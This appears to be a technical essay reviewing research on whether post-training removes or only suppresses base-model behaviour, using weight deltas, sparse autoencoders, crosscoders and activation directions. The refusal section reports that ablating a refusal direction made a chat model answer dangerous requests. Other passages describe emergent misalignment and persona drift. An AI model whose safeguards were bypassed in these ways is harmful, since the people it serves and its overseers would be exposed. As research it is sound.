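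Training at a high learning rate removed the cat habit, but similar habits often survived far longer training at lower rates. A habit that disappeared after 100 steps at one rate could survive 6,000 steps at a tenth of that rate. High rates also damaged performance on difficult reasoning problems, but about 40 examples often restored most of it. In the note's interpretation, training had only shallowly suppressed this ability. The same training run could therefore eliminate one behavior from the model's answers and only hide another.

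The length of training is another difference. The main grammar-trained models had 200,000 iterations of pretraining and 10,000 of fine-tuning, a ratio of 20 to 1. Fine-tuning was a much larger share of their training than the SFT stage was for OLMo 2, but a much smaller share than post-training is at a laboratory that splits its computing evenly between pretraining and post-training. The wrapper experiments also used only supervised training, so they don't show what long reinforcement learning does to an ability learned in pretraining.

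The difference between the tasks may matter most. Counting a's is a separate skill with its own marker, and a network can keep it intact while learning to do something else. An assistant, however, uses the same machinery that continues text to predict every token of its answers. Post-training is therefore very unlikely to remove that machinery completely, but every update can alter it.

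## How much the weights change

When a developer releases an open model's weights from before and after post-training, anyone can subtract one set from the other and see how far the updates moved them. The result is the weight delta, which for a single weight matrix is

ΔW = W_post − W_base

By several measures, post-training makes only small changes to the weights. This suggests a simple argument for suppression. Developers train a base model on trillions of tokens, and a small adjustment at the end could hardly remove what the model learned and replace it with something else. The argument has some force, but how much depends on what "small" means.

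### Measuring a delta

The simplest measure is the relative norm, ‖ΔW‖/‖W_base‖, where W_base is a weight matrix in the base model and ΔW is the change that post-training made to it. The norm of a matrix, written ‖W‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A relative norm of 0.01 means the change is 1 percent as large as the original matrix. Another measure, update sparsity, is the share of individual weights that training left unchanged.

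A weight matrix turns an input vector into an output vector. The singular value decomposition, W = UΣVᵀ, splits that operation into independent channels. Each channel takes the part of the input that lies along one direction (a column of V), multiplies it by a number called a singular value, and adds the result to the output along another direction (a column of U). The rank of the matrix is the number of channels with a singular value above zero. A rank-one delta adds one channel to a layer, while a full-rank delta to a 4096-by-4096 matrix adds 4,096.

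Researchers can also compare a weight matrix's singular value decomposition before and after training. Differences in the singular values show which directions became stronger or weaker. Principal angles measure how far the strongest directions turned. If all the angles are zero, those directions still span the same space.

The change in the weights, or delta, can be small by one measure and large by another. Adding a tiny random number to every weight would change all of them and almost certainly give a full-rank delta, but the delta's norm could be a millionth of the original weights' norm.

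### Early compression results

Much of the early work on deltas had practical aims, such as merging several fine-tuned models or storing many versions of one base model in less space. This work is relevant to suppression because a delta that compresses well probably contains less information than its billions of entries could hold.

Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, deleted a random share p of the entries in the delta (the fine-tuned weights minus the base weights) and multiplied the rest by 1/(1 − p), which keeps each layer's output the same on average. They could delete 90 percent of the delta with little loss of performance, and 99 percent for a 70-billion-parameter maths model. Deleting even 10 percent of the fine-tuned weights themselves made performance collapse. Most entries in the deltas from supervised fine-tuning (SFT) were within 0.002 of zero,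 and the team concluded that SFT mainly unlocks abilities the model already has.

Their method failed on models that had gone through further pretraining, whose deltas reached about 0.03. It is tempting to infer that further pretraining adds abilities and SFT doesn't, but size alone could explain the failure. Random deletion adds noise to each output, with a standard deviation of

√( p/(1 − p) · Σ δⱼ² xⱼ² )

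where δⱼ are the delta's entries for that output and xⱼ are the inputs they multiply. Entries 15 times larger produce 15 times as much noise, whatever they encode. So the experiment is good evidence that SFT deltas were small and redundant, but not that they only unlocked old abilities.

*BitDelta* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) kept the sign of every weight change but replaced the sizes of the changes in each matrix with one number. It first set that number to their average size, then adjusted it using 800 short samples of web text. This caused little loss in performance on 17 models of up to 70 billion parameters. On school maths, the Llama 2 7B base model scored 13.6 percent, its chat version 22.7 percent, and the compressed chat version 20.2 percent.

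Keeping only the delta's strongest channels worked less well. With 128 channels per matrix, the best version scored 17.8 percent, and with 16 it scored 7.1 percent, which is worse than the base model. The delta was evidently spread over many channels. The exact size of each change didn't matter much, but even at one bit per weight, the delta for a 7-billion-parameter model takes up most of a gigabyte, so it could still have contained a lot of information.

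### How many weights change

Reinforcement learning seemed to change far fewer weights than SFT. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published checkpoints from before and after each stage. Reinforcement learning, which they define to include DPO, left between 68.5 and 96 percent of the weights unchanged, compared with 6 to 15 percent for SFT. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero directly from a base model with reinforcement learning for more than 8,000 steps, and 86 percent of the weights stayed the same.

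The changes were sparse but spread across nearly every matrix, and in the four models tested, they had over 99 percent of the maximum possible rank. When the team retrained two models and updated only the weights that had changed the first time, they got almost the same final weights and equal or slightly better average test scores.

The algorithm seems to matter less than how familiar the training text is to the model. SFT on a model's own successful answers left 91 percent of its weights unchanged, while DPO without prior SFT left only about 7 percent unchanged. A model needs little adjustment to learn from text it would probably have written anyway. The KL penalty made almost no difference, as the share of unchanged weights was 69.8 percent with it and 68.8 percent without.

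Part of this sparsity comes from rounding, as Zhu, Zhang and colleagues point out in *The Path Not Taken* (2025). Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighboring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so a weight has to move by about 0.00006 to round to a different value. The team used a learning rate of 0.000001 in its training runs. If each step moves a weight by roughly that much, the weight needs about 60 steps in the same direction before its stored value changes.

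When they raised the learning rate enough for such movements to register, most of the sparsity disappeared. But they don't attribute the sparsity to rounding alone, because the training software kept its running calculations in a more precise format, and runs with different data and algorithms tended to change the same weights.

Mukherjee and colleagues also counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001, so a weight could double from 0.000001 to 0.000002 without being counted as changed. Zhu and colleagues counted a weight as unchanged only if its stored value stayed identical.

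| Starting model | Training | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B base | SFT on maths and code | 0.6% |
| The model from that SFT run | Reinforcement learning on maths and code | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-14B base | SFT on maths | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-14B base | Reinforcement learning on maths | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Reinforcement learning on maths | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Long reinforcement learning on mixed tasks (ProRL) | 38.4% |
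| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Reinforcement learning on maths | 91.7% |

SFT still changes more weights than reinforcement learning under this stricter count. The two Qwen3-14B runs make the fairest comparison because they started from the same base model and ended with similar maths performance. But an assistant usually goes through both stages. In the Qwen3-8B example, SFT had already changed more than 99 percent of the stored weights, so most of them still differed from the base model's after the sparse reinforcement learning that followed.

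### Changes in strength and direction

Zhu and colleagues found a similar gap in the singular values and principal angles. Reinforcement learning left the singular values nearly identical to those of the starting model and barely turned the strongest directions, while SFT changed both much more. Reinforcement learning also tended to avoid the weights that contribute most to a matrix's strongest directions. Earlier experiments had found that disturbing those weights does the most damage to reasoning.

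They explain this partly with a bound on how far the weights can move in one step. If a small step changes the model's outputs by a KL divergence of at most K, then approximately

‖ΔW‖ ≤ √(2K/μ)

where μ measures how sensitive the outputs are to the weights, in the least sensitive of the directions in which training moves them. The bound limits the distance, and the structure of the pretrained network is supposed to determine the direction. To test this, the team rotated the internal coordinates of some layers in a way that left their computations unchanged. In those layers, the overlap with the weights that an ordinary run had changed fell to chance. This is good evidence that pretraining steers later updates, and it fits a picture in which reinforcement learning works around the base model's main channels without overwriting them.

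He and Cao (2025), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, propose a single formula for both kinds of training:

W_post ≈ (UQ)(αΣ)(VQ)ᵀ

Here α multiplies all the main singular values by nearly the same factor, and Q rotates the input and output directions together. In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, α was about 0.90 in every type of matrix. For Llama 3.1 8B it was about 0.996.

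The matching rotation seemed essential. When He and Cao undid it on only one side of the attention matrices, the models' accuracy fell to zero on all four tests. When they restored the match, a small Qwen maths model scored 84.5 percent on school maths, compared with its original 85.1 percent. They conclude that post-training reorients the structure built in pretraining but leaves it intact.

However, almost any small delta should produce a matching rotation. Suppose a group of channels all have the same singular value s. Together they contribute sUVᵀ to the matrix, and rotating both sides by the same orthogonal matrix Q leaves this unchanged, since s(UQ)(VQ)ᵀ = sUQQᵀVᵀ = sUVᵀ. Where singular values are nearly equal, a tiny change to the matrix can therefore rotate the calculated directions a long way without much effect on what the matrix does, whether the change added a gate, deleted something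 or was only noise. Undoing the rotation on one side connects inputs to the wrong outputs, which would break nearly any network.

He and Cao also call the effects of SFT and reinforcement learning on the weights "essentially identical", which seems to contradict Zhu and colleagues. But the two teams mostly measured different things, and two weight changes can fit the same formula even if one is much larger. The changes He and Cao measured in reinforcement-learning models also probably include some effects of SFT, since they compared those models with their base versions. At least one of the models, from DeepSeekMath, had been instruction-tuned first.

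Some of the changes they report are large. In models trained by SFT on long worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, the singular values of one attention matrix in each layer grew to between 1.36 and 1.41 times their original size, so the relative norm of the delta must be at least 0.36. But scaling every channel by the same factor preserves their relative strengths, so the norm probably overstates how much of the original computation changed.

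### Thirteen trained numbers

Counting changed weights can also exaggerate how much a model learned. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, trained so few numbers that the update itself could hold very little information. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes each matrix by

ΔW = UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V describe the matrix's two strongest channels, and the small matrices P₁, P₂ and so on are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁, v₂ and so on, which many matrices can share. Thirteen such numbers take up 26 bytes, but they can alter weights throughout the network.

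With 13 trained parameters, reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on school maths from 76 to 91 percent, while SFT reached 83 percent. With 120 parameters, reinforcement learning reached 95 percent and SFT 84 percent. Morris and colleagues suggest that SFT needs more parameters because it trains a model to reproduce every detail of the example solutions, relevant or not. A pass-or-fail reward provides at most one bit per attempt.

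The jump from 76 to 91 percent probably overstates the improvement in reasoning. In the team's second set of experiments, which used baseline scores from another group, the same model scored 88.2 percent on school maths before training, and training 13 numbers raised that to 91.8. But its average score on six maths tests rose from 40.3 to 50.1 percent, about two thirds of the gain from training all 7.6 billion weights.

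Twenty-six bytes is too little to store the knowledge needed for maths, so nearly all of the model's ability must have been there already. Morris and colleagues suggest that training mainly changed the model's style, perhaps by encouraging longer answers. But the model had already been through instruction tuning, so the experiment can't show that the ability came from pretraining. Qwen models may also have seen similar problems before. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters to do as well.

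This is the best evidence from the weights that post-training can bring out an ability the base model already had. It is much weaker evidence about what happens to the behavior that post-training replaces, because deleting something can take very little information. For example, specifying which one of a matrix's 4,096 channels to delete takes only 12 bits.

### What a small change can destroy

A simple example shows how much damage a small delta can do. Take a 4096-by-4096 matrix whose singular values all equal s. The square of its norm is the sum of the squared singular values, so ‖W‖ = √4096 · s = 64s. Let u be the output direction of one channel and w its input direction, each of length one. The delta

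ΔW = −s·uwᵀ

cancels that channel exactly. Its rank is one and its norm is s, so the relative norm is 1/64, or about 1.6 percent. But the layer now sends nothing along u. Two inputs that differ only along w produce the same output, and later layers can't tell them apart unless the information reaches them by another route.

A gate can look the same by these measures. Suppose v is a direction of length one, at right angles to w, that represents the presence of a chat template. The delta

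ΔW = −s·uvᵀ

also has a rank of one and a relative norm of 1/64. For an input x, the output along u is now s(w·x − v·x). In an ordinary document, v·x is zero and the old signal passes through unchanged. In a chat, v·x is large and pushes the signal below the level at which later layers respond. The channel is intact in this case and gone in the other, although the two deltas are the same size.

Update sparsity can't distinguish suppression from removal either. If u lines up with a single output coordinate, either delta changes at most one row of the matrix, which is 0.02 percent of its weights. If u is spread across all the coordinates, either delta can change nearly every weight. To tell the two apart, researchers have to find out what the directions represent, for example by comparing internal features, or test whether low-rank retraining quickly restores base-like output.

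A small delta is still evidence against wholesale removal. Deleting k channels from this matrix gives a relative norm of √k/64, so a delta with a relative norm of 10 percent could delete at most about 41 of the 4,096. Real matrices have unequal singular values, and a smaller delta is enough to delete their weaker channels. Deleting a channel with a tenth of the typical strength takes a relative norm of only about 0.16 percent. If an uncommon behavior depends on weak channels, post-training could erase it while barely increasing the size of the delta. A small delta is therefore good evidence that most of a base model's computations survive, but not that any particular behavior does.

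### Whether the change is still small

Most of these measurements come from models trained with much less reinforcement learning than leading developers now use. An even split of compute between pretraining and post-training, like the one Singh reported, could produce much larger weight changes.

Even with a bound on each update, thousands of small steps can add up to a large change. Taking 100 times as many steps makes the delta about 10 times as large if the steps point in unrelated directions, and 100 times as large if they all point the same way. In the equal-channel example, a delta 10 times as large allows 100 times as many deletions.

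The evidence on longer training is mixed. The ProRL project trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for over 3,000 steps. Zhu and colleagues found that 38.4 and 36.3 percent of the weights were unchanged in two of its checkpoints, compared with 45.5 to 53.8 percent in three other runs from the same starting model. ProRL also used a wider range of tasks, so longer training may not be the only reason for the difference. Even so, the singular values and strongest directions in the ProRL checkpoints stayed fairly stable.

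Mukherjee and colleagues found that sparsity, the share of weights left unchanged, fell during one training run and then appeared to level off at around 80 percent. They said much longer training might reduce it further but thought this less likely, partly because R1-Zero's sparsity was 86 percent, a figure that depends on their looser definition of an unchanged weight.

More compute doesn't necessarily change the weights proportionally more, because reinforcement learning uses much of its compute to generate attempts rather than to update weights. Morris and colleagues found that larger models got most of the benefit of training with fewer trained parameters, which suggests that the largest models may need only small updates for some tasks.

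None of these studies measured a model released in 2026, and no public measurement of the weight delta appears to exist for reinforcement learning at the scale leading laboratories now use. Outsiders can't calculate the delta for closed models such as Claude. For open models, they would ideally have the base model and a checkpoint from after each training stage, to separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of SFT.

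## Which internal features survive post-training

Weight deltas show how far post-training moved a model's weights, but not what those weights compute. To study the computation, researchers look at activations, the vectors of numbers that each layer passes to the next as the model processes text. If post-training only suppresses a base-model behavior, the internal features behind it should still exist in the assistant but be active less often.

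### Sparse autoencoders and transfer

Networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to separate them. It converts an activation vector h into a long list of feature strengths f₁, f₂, …, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector as

ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

where dⱼ is the direction that belongs to feature j and b is a constant. Training minimizes the reconstruction error ‖h − ĥ‖² while limiting how many features can be active at once. Many of the resulting features correspond to recognizable concepts, which researchers identify by reading the texts that activate them most.

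Researchers test transfer by training an SAE on activations from one layer of the base model, then applying it unchanged to the same layer of the post-trained chat model. If the reconstruction error stays low and about as many features are active as before, the base model's features can describe most of what that layer represents in the chat model.

Connor Kissane and three colleagues reported the first well-known result of this kind in 2024. They showed that SAEs trained on a base model can reconstruct the activations of its instruction-tuned version, according to *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025). The 2024 paper's title, *SAEs (usually) transfer between base and chat models*, indicates that there were exceptions. Marks and colleagues cite this and later work as evidence that post-training mostly reuses the concepts a model learned in pretraining.

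Transfer is limited evidence against removal. If post-training deleted a feature, an SAE trained on the base model would never activate that feature on the chat model, and its reconstruction wouldn't get any worse. The SAE could also miss a small addition. If a new direction accounted for 1 percent of the variation in the chat model's activations, the SAE could ignore it and still reconstruct the other 99 percent. Researchers therefore also need to compare how active each feature is in the two models on the same text.

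In section 7.6 of its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), Anthropic compared the features of an early post-training snapshot with those of the final model. Its researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of a snapshot taken during post-training, and checked that reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable on other snapshots. Feature activity barely changed on documents like those used in pretraining. It changed a lot on ordinary chat questions, but mostly in features for the format of the conversation, such as the colon after "Human".

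We would expect this if the chat format controls a gate and the model's processing of ordinary documents stays intact. But both snapshots date from after post-training began, so comparing them can't show what changed at the start. The SAE also came from a partly post-trained model, so it would probably have no feature for anything the model had already lost.

Some features did become less active. On tests designed to elicit misbehavior, these included a feature for mystical-sounding, often harmful AI personas and another for jailbreaks that describe misaligned AIs. On questions asking for the model's opinions, a feature for AI self-reflection decreased the most. We would expect lower activity if post-training suppressed these features. A stronger test would be to check whether the persona feature still responds fully to a story about a mystical AI, since a random sample of documents might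 not include one.

### Sorting features with a crosscoder

A crosscoder learns one set of features from two models at once. For each text, it computes a single list of feature strengths from both models' activations, then reconstructs each model's activations with its own set of directions:

ĥ_base = Σ fⱼ dⱼ_base + b_base

ĥ_chat = Σ fⱼ dⱼ_chat + b_chat

If a feature is useful for only one model, its direction in the other should shrink to zero. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, measure this with a ratio of the two lengths:

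Rⱼ = ½ · [ 1 + (‖dⱼ_chat‖ − ‖dⱼ_base‖) / max(‖dⱼ_chat‖, ‖dⱼ_base‖) ]

A score of 0.5 means the feature's direction is equally long in the base and chat models. The score is 1 if the direction has no length in the base model and 0 if it has no length in the chat model. Features above 0.9 are called chat-only, those below 0.1 base-only, and those between 0.4 and 0.6 shared. A chat-only feature can therefore still have a base direction up to a fifth as long as its chat direction.

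In early crosscoder results, features separated clearly into these groups, and researchers suspected that the chat-only features were concepts that fine-tuning had introduced. Minder and colleagues repeated the experiment on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and its chat version. They found 3,176 chat-only features, but most were artifacts of the crosscoder's training loss.

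The standard loss includes an L1 penalty, a charge proportional to each feature's strength and the combined length of its two directions. This can shrink a weak direction to nothing. In a simplified case, suppose a feature has strength 1, and one model needs a direction of length c to represent it. Training chooses the length n that minimizes

(c − n)² + μn

where μ is the size of the penalty. The best choice is n = c − μ/2, or zero if that is negative. With μ = 1, a feature that needs a length of 5 in the chat model gets 4.5, while one that needs 0.4 in the base model gets zero. The feature then looks chat-only even though the base model has it too.

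Training with this loss can also split one shared concept into two features. A shared feature with directions of length 3 in each model adds as much to the loss as a chat-only and a base-only feature, each of length 3, that are always active together, so the loss doesn't favor the shared version. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, in which a chat-only and a base-only feature pointed in exactly the same direction.

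To detect these errors, they calculated how much of each supposedly chat-only feature would best help reconstruct the base model's activations. A value near zero meant the feature was specific to the chat model. They then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest features across a batch of text and has no direct penalty on length. This discourages splitting a shared concept, because the split version uses two of the limited places instead of one. Most of the chat-only features this crosscoder found passed the test.

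### What is specific to the chat model

The remaining chat-only features mostly concern an assistant's work. Several respond to different reasons for refusing a request, and others to jokes, false claims by the user, missing information or the requested length of an answer. One is about 3.6 times as active when a user asks the model "When were you scared?" as when the user asks when people are scared. About 40 percent of the chat-only features are active mainly on chat template markers.

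Minder and colleagues also tested whether these features affect behavior. They ran the base model up to the middle layer, added some of the chat-only features to its activations, and passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They measured the KL divergence between this hybrid's output and the chat model's. Adding the more specific half of the 3,176 top-ranked features reduced the divergence by 50 percent over the first nine response tokens they measured, compared with 6 percent for the less specific half. Using the chat model's activations only at the template markers worked at least as well as adding the more specific half.

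Much of the difference in early layers is concentrated where the formatting marks the text as a chat, which supports the idea of a context-dependent gate. But the later layers always came from the chat model, so the experiment can't show whether the base model's later layers would respond the same way.

The features also leave much of the divergence unexplained. Adding everything the crosscoder captured reduced the divergence by 78 percent at the start of a response but by only 59 percent over full responses, where the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct reduced it slightly more. More than half of the relevant information could therefore lie outside the features anyone can yet name.

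Even a genuine chat-only feature may not represent a new concept. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a concept the model learned in post-training from an old one that now responds to different text. For example, a feature for apologies might appear in the base model only in letters and dialogue, but appear in the chat model whenever a user asks for something dangerous, so it would look chat-only on those requests.

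They also left the base-only features largely unexplored, although these are the most relevant to removal. Such a feature could represent a computation that post-training deleted, or one that the model only stopped using on the sampled texts.

### Two refinements from 2026

BatchTopK fixed the false positives, but it can also miss real changes. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, studied ten models that researchers had fine-tuned on something narrow, such as a false fact about baking. These changes are so small that a crosscoder spends its limited features on what the models share. Their version reserves some features for the differences and adds a term to the loss:

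‖ (h_tuned − h_start) − Σ fⱼ (dⱼ_tuned − dⱼ_start) ‖²

The sum includes only the reserved features. In all ten models, this method found features that controlled or clearly reflected the trained behavior. Ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders found such features in at most half. When the team compared two identical models, every reserved feature had a length ratio close to 0.5, so the method doesn't seem to produce false differences.

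Some of these features also worked in the model before fine-tuning. That model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F for a cake, but agreed when the team added the cake feature to its activations. Kassem and colleagues interpret similar results for harmful advice as evidence of a capability that was already present but inactive. The results show more directly that the starting model's later layers could already respond to the feature, even if its earlier layers never produced it.

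The match wasn't always exact. A feature from a model trained to prefer cats made the starting model talk more about animals in general, including dogs and dolphins. Most of the starting models had already been trained as assistants, so the results cover a small amount of extra training rather than all of post-training.

The label "shared" can be misleading too, because the length ratio ignores direction. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) found that a standard crosscoder labelled many features as shared although their directions in the two models were almost unrelated. Some features they found with an improved version pointed in opposite directions in the two models. The models had different architectures and no common training, so the problem is probably much smaller for a base model and the assistant trained from it, but researchers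 should still compare directions as well as lengths before concluding that a feature survived.

### Facts and truth carry over

Researchers can also start with a concept and look for its direction in the model's activations, without training a dictionary of features. To find a truth direction, they average the activations on true statements and subtract the average on false ones. Du and colleagues did this for Llama 3.1 8B and its Instruct version. A classifier built from the base model's direction separated true from false statements in the Instruct model's activations with 81 to 99 percent accuracy on six datasets. It was at most 2.3 percentage points less accurate than a classifier built from the Instruct model itself. Adding or subtracting the base direction also switched the Instruct model's answers between "true" and "false" about as well as using the Instruct model's own direction.

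To find where the models store facts, researchers copied activations from a true statement (e.g. Paris is in France) into the same position in a false one (e.g. Seattle is in France). If the answer moved toward "true", that position carried the relevant knowledge. The resulting maps for the base and Instruct models were almost the same, with correlations of at least 0.98 on all seven datasets.

Activations copied from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained model, but copying in the other direction often failed. The post-trained model could still use knowledge in the base model's form, but it also represented knowledge in ways the base model couldn't use. Post-training seems to have reshaped these representations while keeping them compatible with the originals, so it is unlikely to have removed ordinary factual knowledge.

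### Refusal in base and chat models

Base models can refuse harmful requests even without post-training. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and their chat versions. The base models refused 48 percent on average, and the chat models 90 percent. Both refused only 3 percent of harmless requests.

They then used a method from earlier work by Arditi and colleagues, who had found that refusal in chat models depends largely on one direction. To find this refusal direction r, researchers subtract the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. Adding r to the activations makes a model refuse more. To remove the direction, they subtract the part of each activation that lies along it:

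h′ = h − r̂(r̂ · h)

where r̂ is r scaled to length one. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, a direction taken from the chat model worked in the base model. Adding refusal directions pushed the base models' refusal rate on harmful requests above 88 percent, and removing the direction almost eliminated their refusals. Kissane and colleagues concluded that post-training had strengthened a mechanism these base models already used.

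But the developers had pretrained both models after ChatGPT's release, so the base models may have learned to refuse from chatbot transcripts. LLaMA 1 7B is a useful contrast because its web data came from before November 2022. It also refused about half the harmful requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, while its chat version, Vicuna, gave long moral explanations. Adding a refusal direction to LLaMA 1 still produced refusals, but when the direction came from the base model, LLaMA 1 often said it couldn't help or didn't understand. Removing the direction didn't stop the base model's refusals. In Vicuna, removing the chat direction stopped refusals, but removing the base direction did not.

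The difference may arise because post-training built a new mechanism in LLaMA 1 but only strengthened an existing one in models whose pretraining data already included chatbot refusals. Kissane and colleagues point out that LLaMA 1 is also a weaker model, which could explain the difference. In a comment on the post, one of them reported that Pythia 12B, another base model with well-documented training data, refused 13 percent of harmful requests. When the prompt included Vicuna's introductory line, which describes a polite assistant, it refused all of them, though often by claiming incompetence. So refusal rates in base models, including the 48 percent figure, depend heavily on the prompt.

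Du and colleagues tested the opposite transfer, from base to post-trained model, and concluded that it mostly fails. The table gives the percentage of requests each post-trained model refused. "Own" means that model's own refusal direction, and "base" means the base model's. The four unmodified models each refused at most 3 percent of harmless requests.

| Post-trained model | Harmful, no change | Harmful, own removed | Harmful, base removed | Harmless, own added | Harmless, base added |
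|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 98 | 1 | 95 | 100 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B after Tulu 3 SFT | 99 | 79 | 99 | 100 | 85 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98 | 0 | 87 | 75 | 9 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | 85 | 4 | 13 | 68 | 27 |

Qwen is a clear exception, since removing the base direction cut its refusals almost as much as removing its own. Adding the base direction also worked well in the Tulu model. The Llama base direction may have been a poor one, because the base model refused only 21 percent of harmful requests and removing its own direction lowered that only to 17 percent. In a model that seldom refuses, subtracting averages may capture the difference between harmful and harmless topics more than the decision to refuse.

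Much stronger refusal after post-training could explain why, in Gemma, the chat direction controls the base model but the base direction barely affects the chat model. Suppose a model refuses when its refusal signal exceeds 1, and a harmful request produces a signal of 1.2 in the base model and 4 in the chat model. If the two models' directions have a cosine similarity of 0.6, removing the other model's direction from either model reduces its signal by 0.6², or 36 percent. The base model's signal falls to 0.77, so it stops refusing, but the chat model's falls only to 2.56, so it still refuses.

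That explanation requires a fair amount of overlap between the directions, but in Llama 3.1, Du and colleagues found very low similarity between the base model's direction and that of either post-trained model. Part of the difference may come from the method, since they used different prompt formats and took the directions from different token positions. But post-training probably did change how this model represents refusal.

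The two post-trained Llama models share a base model but come from different developers. Even so, adding the Tulu model's direction to the Instruct model made it refuse 98 percent of harmless requests, and removing it cut refusals of harmful ones from 98 to 36 percent. Both developers' training may have built on the same structure in the base model, and may also have used similar examples of refusals.

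When its own refusal direction was removed, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct refused only 1 percent of harmful requests. Removing one direction can't teach a model how to answer them, so the ability must still have been there. In this case, the evidence that refusal was gating the ability is strong. However, the answers sounded like an assistant's rather than a base model's. In the team's example, the model called a request for dangerous instructions "thrilling" and then eagerly answered it.

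### Toxicity after DPO

In *A mechanistic understanding of alignment algorithms* (2024), Lee and colleagues studied how DPO reduces toxic language and found a less centralized kind of suppression. According to Du and colleagues' summary, the vectors that promote toxic words remain, but the model learns offsets throughout the network that bypass them.

Suppose a neuron adds a toxic vector to the output whenever its input signal exceeds 2, and some prompt produces a signal of 3 in the base model. Training could shift the earlier layers slightly so that the same prompt produces a signal of only 1.5. This offset leaves the neuron and its toxic vector unchanged, but the prompt no longer activates the neuron. A context that raised the signal by more than 0.5 would bring the old behavior back.

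This fits the definition of suppression very closely. If many small offsets keep the toxic vectors inactive, removing any one offset might have little effect, so there may be no single component that controls the suppression. The study covers only one behavior and one training method, though, and DPO usually changes a model less than full post-training does.

### The Assistant Axis

If post-training mostly selects one persona from those learned in pretraining, the base model should already have some representation of an assistant-like character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu and colleagues looked for one. They prompted three open chat models with 27 to 70 billion parameters to play 275 characters, including an editor, a jester and a ghost, and recorded the average activations for each character.

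The researchers define the Assistant Axis as the difference between the average activation for the Assistant and the average for the other characters. It closely matched the direction along which the characters' activations varied most. Consultants and analysts were near the Assistant's end, and ghosts and hermits were near the other. The axis looked very similar when the researchers extracted it from the base versions of some of the models, where it was associated with human roles such as therapists, consultants and coaches.

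Moving the chat models along the axis, away from the Assistant, made them more willing to take on other identities, and some invented human names and careers. When pushed further, they sometimes wrote mystical, poetic prose regardless of the prompt. Long conversations about emotions or the nature of AI could cause a similar drift without intervention, while conversations about coding did not.

This is good evidence that other personas survive post-training and that context can bring them back. But a ghost or a poet is still a character, and producing one isn't the same as continuing a user's document without adopting a character. Nobody appears to have measured the model's position on the axis during a reversion like the ones in 2026. If the model were writing as a raw text predictor, its position should change with the kind of speaker in the text, but if it stayed near the Assistant throughout,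 the output would more likely be an assistant's imitation of a document.

### Damage to the persona machinery

Under the persona selection model, later training mostly changes which character a language model plays. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, argue that some training also damages the model's ability to represent characters. They studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. Researchers usually explain this as a shift in the Assistant toward a more malicious persona.

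In one study, four large models that had already been trained as assistants answered a moral questionnaire as 100 different characters, ten times each. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o gave the highest or lowest possible rating 73 percent of the time, up from 19 percent. The characters also became less consistent. The study's consistency score (one divided by the average spread of repeated answers) fell by 75 percent, averaged across the four models.

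Harmful content made the damage worse, but much of it also occurred after harmless training on secure code. After that training, GPT-4o chose an extreme rating 48 percent of the time, and the average consistency score fell by 60 percent. The models showed no detectable loss of accuracy on a general knowledge test after the insecure-code training, so the damage wasn't simply a general decline in ability.

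Costa and Vicente also examined the activations of Qwen3-235B as it prepared to play 1,000 characters. They measured the participation ratio,

PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

where each λᵢ is the amount of variation along one independent direction. If the characters vary equally along four directions, the ratio is 4. If 97 percent of the variation lies along one direction and 1 percent along each of the others, it is about 1.06. Moving every character the same distance toward malice wouldn't change the ratio.

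The ratio in the final layer fell by 10.5 percent after training on insecure code, about 7 points more than it fell after training on secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, the difference was only about half a point. This suggests that the model's characters became less distinct near the output, while most of the network still separated them about as well as after training on secure code. The result comes from only one training run of each kind.

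This is evidence for reshaping rather than removal, because nobody tested how quickly the lost range would return with more training. It also doesn't show what post-training does to a base model. But if short fine-tuning on harmless code can make a model's characters less stable, post-training, which is much longer, might well do the same.

### Wiring and the easiest features to find

A feature can survive post-training while its effects change. Suppose a base model and its assistant both have a feature that detects an unfinished sentence. Later layers might use it to supply the next word in the base model, but to point out that the message seems incomplete in the assistant. An SAE or crosscoder applied to the feature's layer would find it equally active in both models and classify it as shared. To find the difference, researchers would have to trace the feature's connections to later layers,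 or add the feature to both models' activations and compare what they write.

Interpretability tools may also be better at finding the features most likely to have survived. Marks and colleagues concede that features reused from pretraining may be easier to interpret than features learned in post-training. A concept from human writing usually has a name and many examples, which a feature that emerged during reinforcement learning on code may lack. If reused features are easier to interpret, researchers will find them disproportionately often and overestimate how much of the model they account for.

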